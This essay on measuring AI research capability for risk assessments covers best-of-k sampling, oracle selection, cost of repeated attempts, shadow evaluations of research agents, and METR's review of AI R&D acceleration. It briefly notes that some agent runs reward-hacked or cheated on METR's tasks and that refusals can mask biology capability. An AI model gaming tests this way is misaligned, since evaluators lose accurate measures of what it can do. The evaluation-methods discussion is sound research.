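Researchers have often seen a model do much better than its average. Garikaparthi and colleagues, whose agent beat the baseline in only one of 15 runs across five tasks, call this a "capability–reliability gap". But a single success gives little information about how many attempts a user would need. If the five tasks were equally hard, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 0.2% to 32%, so a user might need anywhere from two to about 400 attempts for an even chance of success.

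Identifying the good attempt is harder. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person that long. To check that its tests could still measure better performance, METR also scored a hypothetical "composite" agent that does as well on each task as the best real agent did. The composite's time horizon was about 10 hours, which METR warned is much too high as an estimate of capability. The composite uses the luckiest agent on each task, chosen after the results are known, and may include runs that cheated. This is oracle selection. On MLE-bench and OWE-Bench, users who chose by validation score captured only a little over half of the gain from oracle selection.

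AI developers can easily afford repeated attempts at small problems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Ten 24-hour sessions with GLM 5.2 on one Kaggle problem cost roughly $360 to $970, about what the median researcher uses in a day or two. But these problems fit on one GPU. A developer that can afford ten attempts at a small training problem may be able to afford only one full training run of a large model.

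### Spending or ability

With a reliable checker and unlimited attempts, even a very weak model might eventually succeed. A best-of-k result could then show how much the evaluator spent and little about the model. Putting a price on success makes this objection easier to judge. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an even chance of at least one success takes

log 0.5 / log(1 − p)

attempts. The table uses the cost of a GLM 5.2 session, $36 to $97.

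| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | $250 to $680 |
| 1% | 69 | $2,500 to $6,700 |
| 0.1% | 693 | $25,000 to $67,000 |

Almost any company could afford the result in the top row, but few would pay for the one in the bottom row unless it was very valuable. Those that did would also need a checker that rarely accepts a failed attempt.

Single-attempt scores also depend on spending. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, though it saw only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. Since every score reflects some budget, the objection about spending is a reason to state the cost and check whether a cheaper model does as well for the same money, not to report only single attempts. On the flight-delay task, for example, three attempts with a small model nearly matched one attempt with a larger one.

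### People also get more tries

People also do better with more tries, so giving a model eight attempts and a person one would be unfair. But human results are often already selected from several attempts. MLE-bench's medal thresholds come from competitors who could check their submissions against the public leaderboard. Agents can't, so letting a user choose among an agent's attempts makes the conditions more similar.

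The same problem affects comparisons with the best person in a group. Anthropic's RNA test, for example, compares a model's average over eight attempts with the top score among 57 people. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the top score should be about 2.3 standard deviations above the human average. Some of that lead is skill that the person would show again, while a model's attempts differ mostly by chance. Neither the model's average nor its best-of-eight score is therefore exactly comparable to the top human score.

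A fair comparison between models and human experts gives both the same budget, as RE-Bench does with hours. For a safety decision, the amount of work an AI developer can get done matters more. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model for a weekend, which it could not do with human experts.

### Selection within a run

Because strong agents already select among many solutions within one run, an evaluator who repeats the run may gain less than with older agents. Brilliantov and colleagues found that running three GLM 5.2 sessions side by side for 24 hours, rather than one, raised the self-selected percentile only from 66.5 to 67.8, and the percentile with oracle selection from 69.3 to 71.8. Choosing among separate attempts of up to six hours had added nine points, though on a larger set of competitions. The three long sessions shared one GPU, so three full attempts on separate machines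 might have added more.

On OWE-Bench, choosing among eight attempts would probably still add about seven points to Claude Fable 5.2's average. When an agent does more of the selection itself, its single-attempt score rises and reflects more of its capability.

Repeated unsupervised attempts may also differ from how researchers use agents. OpenAI reports that, among its researchers' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. An agent that makes a mistake in every run might never succeed alone, however many attempts it gets, but a researcher who spots the mistake can correct it in a minute. In such cases, even best-of-k understates what the model can contribute.

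### Research without an automatic score

Much AI research has no equivalent of a validation score. Researchers have to decide which question to pursue, what evidence would settle it, and when to give up on an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this kind of work with "shadow evaluations". An agent receives the main question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote it review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

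The team used research questions from two papers. The first was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's persona as a set of separate traits by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, GPU time and internet access. It ran under OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold.

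The reviewers rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents fixed faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

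The agents then dropped those hypotheses after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the detector question rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that the requested kind of detector could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.

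There were too few runs to rule out that more attempts would have helped. Kirgis and colleagues ran the detector question again with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw most of the same weaknesses. None of the three full runs succeeded, but an agent with a 63% success rate would still fail three times in a row in about 5% of cases. The similarity of the failures is better evidence that more attempts wouldn't have helped much. If the agent abandons its best idea too early in every attempt, the attempts will differ little in quality, and choosing the best one won't add much.

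Choosing the best of eight papers would also have been difficult. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers and never recommended acceptance. However, both papers were bad, so the team can't tell whether the AI reviewer would have accepted a good one. If it rejects everything, it can't be used to pick the best paper. Another reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents trusted it too much. Human experts are more reliable, but they may need days for each paper, so their time would limit the number of attempts long before the cost of the model did.

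Conference peer review is a cheaper way to check research, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could easily misuse it by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the acceptances. This would be a best-of-k result reported without k. The reported total for AI Scientist-v2, an earlier research system, was three workshop submissions, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold.

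Review scores are also noisy. In two experiments, the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, and about half of the variation in scores was subjective. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If scores for AI-written papers were equally noisy, only about half of the apparent gain from picking the highest-scoring one would be real.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their shadow evaluations. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had no answer, which may have encouraged the negative results. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had restricted that model's abilities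 in frontier AI research, and developers have released stronger models since. Two pilot runs without extended reasoning produced worse papers, so elicitation affects this kind of work even when nobody can select outputs by score.

### Benchmark results as upper bounds

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what the model could do in practice, because agents had rarely performed as well in real settings as on benchmarks. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. In early 2025, METR also found that AI tools gave experienced open-source developers little or no productivity benefit, even though models could by then do many hour-long tasks on its benchmark.

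*Against the METR graph*, Witkin's broader criticism of METR's time horizons, quotes METR's list of ways its test tasks differ from real work. All the tasks are scored automatically, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. Few require the agent to conserve a scarce resource, and few have a penalty for mistakes. Best-of-k works because scoring is automatic and mistakes have little consequence, so repeated attempts may raise results most on the tasks that are least like ordinary research.

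A single-attempt score can understate what a user would get from several attempts at the same kind of task while also overstating how useful the model is in a laboratory, and the two errors generally won't cancel out.

Some important parts of AI development have automatic scores, such as the speed of a training run or a GPU kernel. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the shadow evaluation team, accepts that progress on such problems has been fast and that companies use agents for them productively. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists best speedups on a kernel task of 399 times for Mythos Preview, 190 times for Claude Opus 4.6 and 252 times for the older Opus 4.5. A best result depends partly on luck, so the drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 doesn't necessarily mean the newer model was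 worse at writing kernels.

How much this matters for AI progress depends on the share of the work that has a score. If agents speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor of s and leave the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup as

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose half of the work has automatic scores and agents do that half three times as fast. Overall progress is then 1.5 times as fast. If best-of-k raises the speedup on that half from three to four, the overall speedup rises only to 1.6, and even a hundredfold speedup on that half would keep it below 2. If 90% of the work has automatic scores, the same change from three to four raises the overall speedup from 2.5 to 3.1. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research, so the share of work with automatic scores is unknown.

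But an agent that can't complete a research project alone may still speed up the part without scores if people supply the judgement. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of this to AI, mainly to AI assisting researchers rather than working on its own. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

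### AI research compared with other hazards

Some evaluators might claim that tests of AI research understate capability more than tests of other hazards do. For repeated attempts, this seems right when the comparison is with knowledge questions or written advice on biology, where users usually have no way to check which answer is best. AI developers also have more computing power for repeated attempts than most people who might misuse a model.

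The claim does not hold for many cybersecurity tests. Repeated attempts raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result on CyScenarioBench by 33 points, while repeated attempts with self-selection raised GLM 5.2's result on MLE-bench by about 11 points. The comparison somewhat favours cybersecurity, because an attacker on a live network might not get a second attempt.

Refusals can also hide a model's capability on biology tests. On OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, counting refusals as correct answers raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 27 points. The true effect of refusals is probably smaller, but someone who got around them might gain more than a user gains from repeated attempts at an engineering task.

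These figures come from different models, numbers of attempts and selection rules, so comparing them isn't a reliable way to rank the hazards. A proper test would run the same model in every domain with the same budget, have it choose among its attempts using only information a user could see, and measure the gain on new tasks. None of the studies behind these figures does this.

### What a risk assessment should report

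A small invented example shows how many different results one model can have on one test. Suppose the true quality of its attempts averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Validation scores have an error of 0.10 and hidden test scores an error of 0.05. An evaluator runs eight attempts and can expect roughly these figures:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 0.50 |
| Highest validation score | 0.70 |
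| Hidden test score of the attempt with the highest validation score | 0.60 |
| Highest hidden test score | 0.66 |
| Attempt with the highest hidden test score, re-scored on fresh data | 0.63 |

If the alert threshold were 0.62, the model's single-attempt and self-selected scores would fall below it, but its oracle-selected score would exceed it. The validation score of 0.70 is useful mostly as a sign of noise. A user with the same validation data can expect 0.60, while someone with a checker as good as the evaluator's hidden test can expect 0.63. The safer figure for a developer that could collect more validation data is therefore 0.63.

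A risk assessment should give the single-attempt average, the self-selected result and the re-scored oracle result, and say how the evaluator chose each winner. It should also state k, the number of attempts behind the estimate, and the total cost, including failed attempts, computing time and any human review. The evaluator should fix k in advance, at a number that the people of concern could plausibly afford. Any threshold has to use the same measure as the result, because a best-of-eight score can cross a threshold meant for average scores even when the average does not.

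Evaluators already follow parts of this advice. Brilliantov and colleagues report both self-selected and oracle results for MLE-bench, and they give every method the same time and hardware. For NatureBench, a set of 40 scientific research tasks, their main measure is how often the oracle's choice beats the best published result. Readers can't work out from that figure alone how often a user would have succeeded.

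METR reports how its decisions about doubtful runs affect the result, which is more useful to readers than a single, seemingly exact number. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes when METR counted reward hacking as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted it as success. Removing seven faulty tasks gave 3 hours 28 minutes. METR judged that none of these changes would alter its conclusion about risk.

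### What developers relied on in 2026

Google DeepMind used a RE-Bench average when it judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its alert threshold, so a different way of counting attempts could have affected that decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have relied more on internal evidence.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the top human result on every one of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks. The tests were then no longer informative, because even a much higher best-of-k score would not have passed another human benchmark. Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold, because the model could not replace research scientists and engineers. Anthropic later compared Claude Mythos 5 with its human engineers and with the trend in earlier models. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research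 staff.

Internal evidence can be weak too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

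In August, according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said that AI had not yet brought about "a doubling of the pace of progress", the point at which it expects self-improvement to become a concern. It was less confident of this than before because its best internal benchmarks were barely keeping up with the models. METR then spent about 11 weeks examining surveys, interviews, computing data and scores for unreleased models. In November it concluded that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that progress appeared to have already passed Anthropic's threshold.

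METR's main estimate still comes from benchmarks, but it measures how fast Anthropic's scores rise from model to model, not whether one model passes a test. Its range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Anthropic also cut from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check.

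OpenAI's September report tracks how much its researchers use agents, how many experiments they run, and how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI warns that the number of experiments is hard to interpret because its computing power has also grown. The success rates are closer to what best-of-k is meant to estimate, because they come from real work in which researchers can correct an agent or try again. OpenAI found that these rates rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty.
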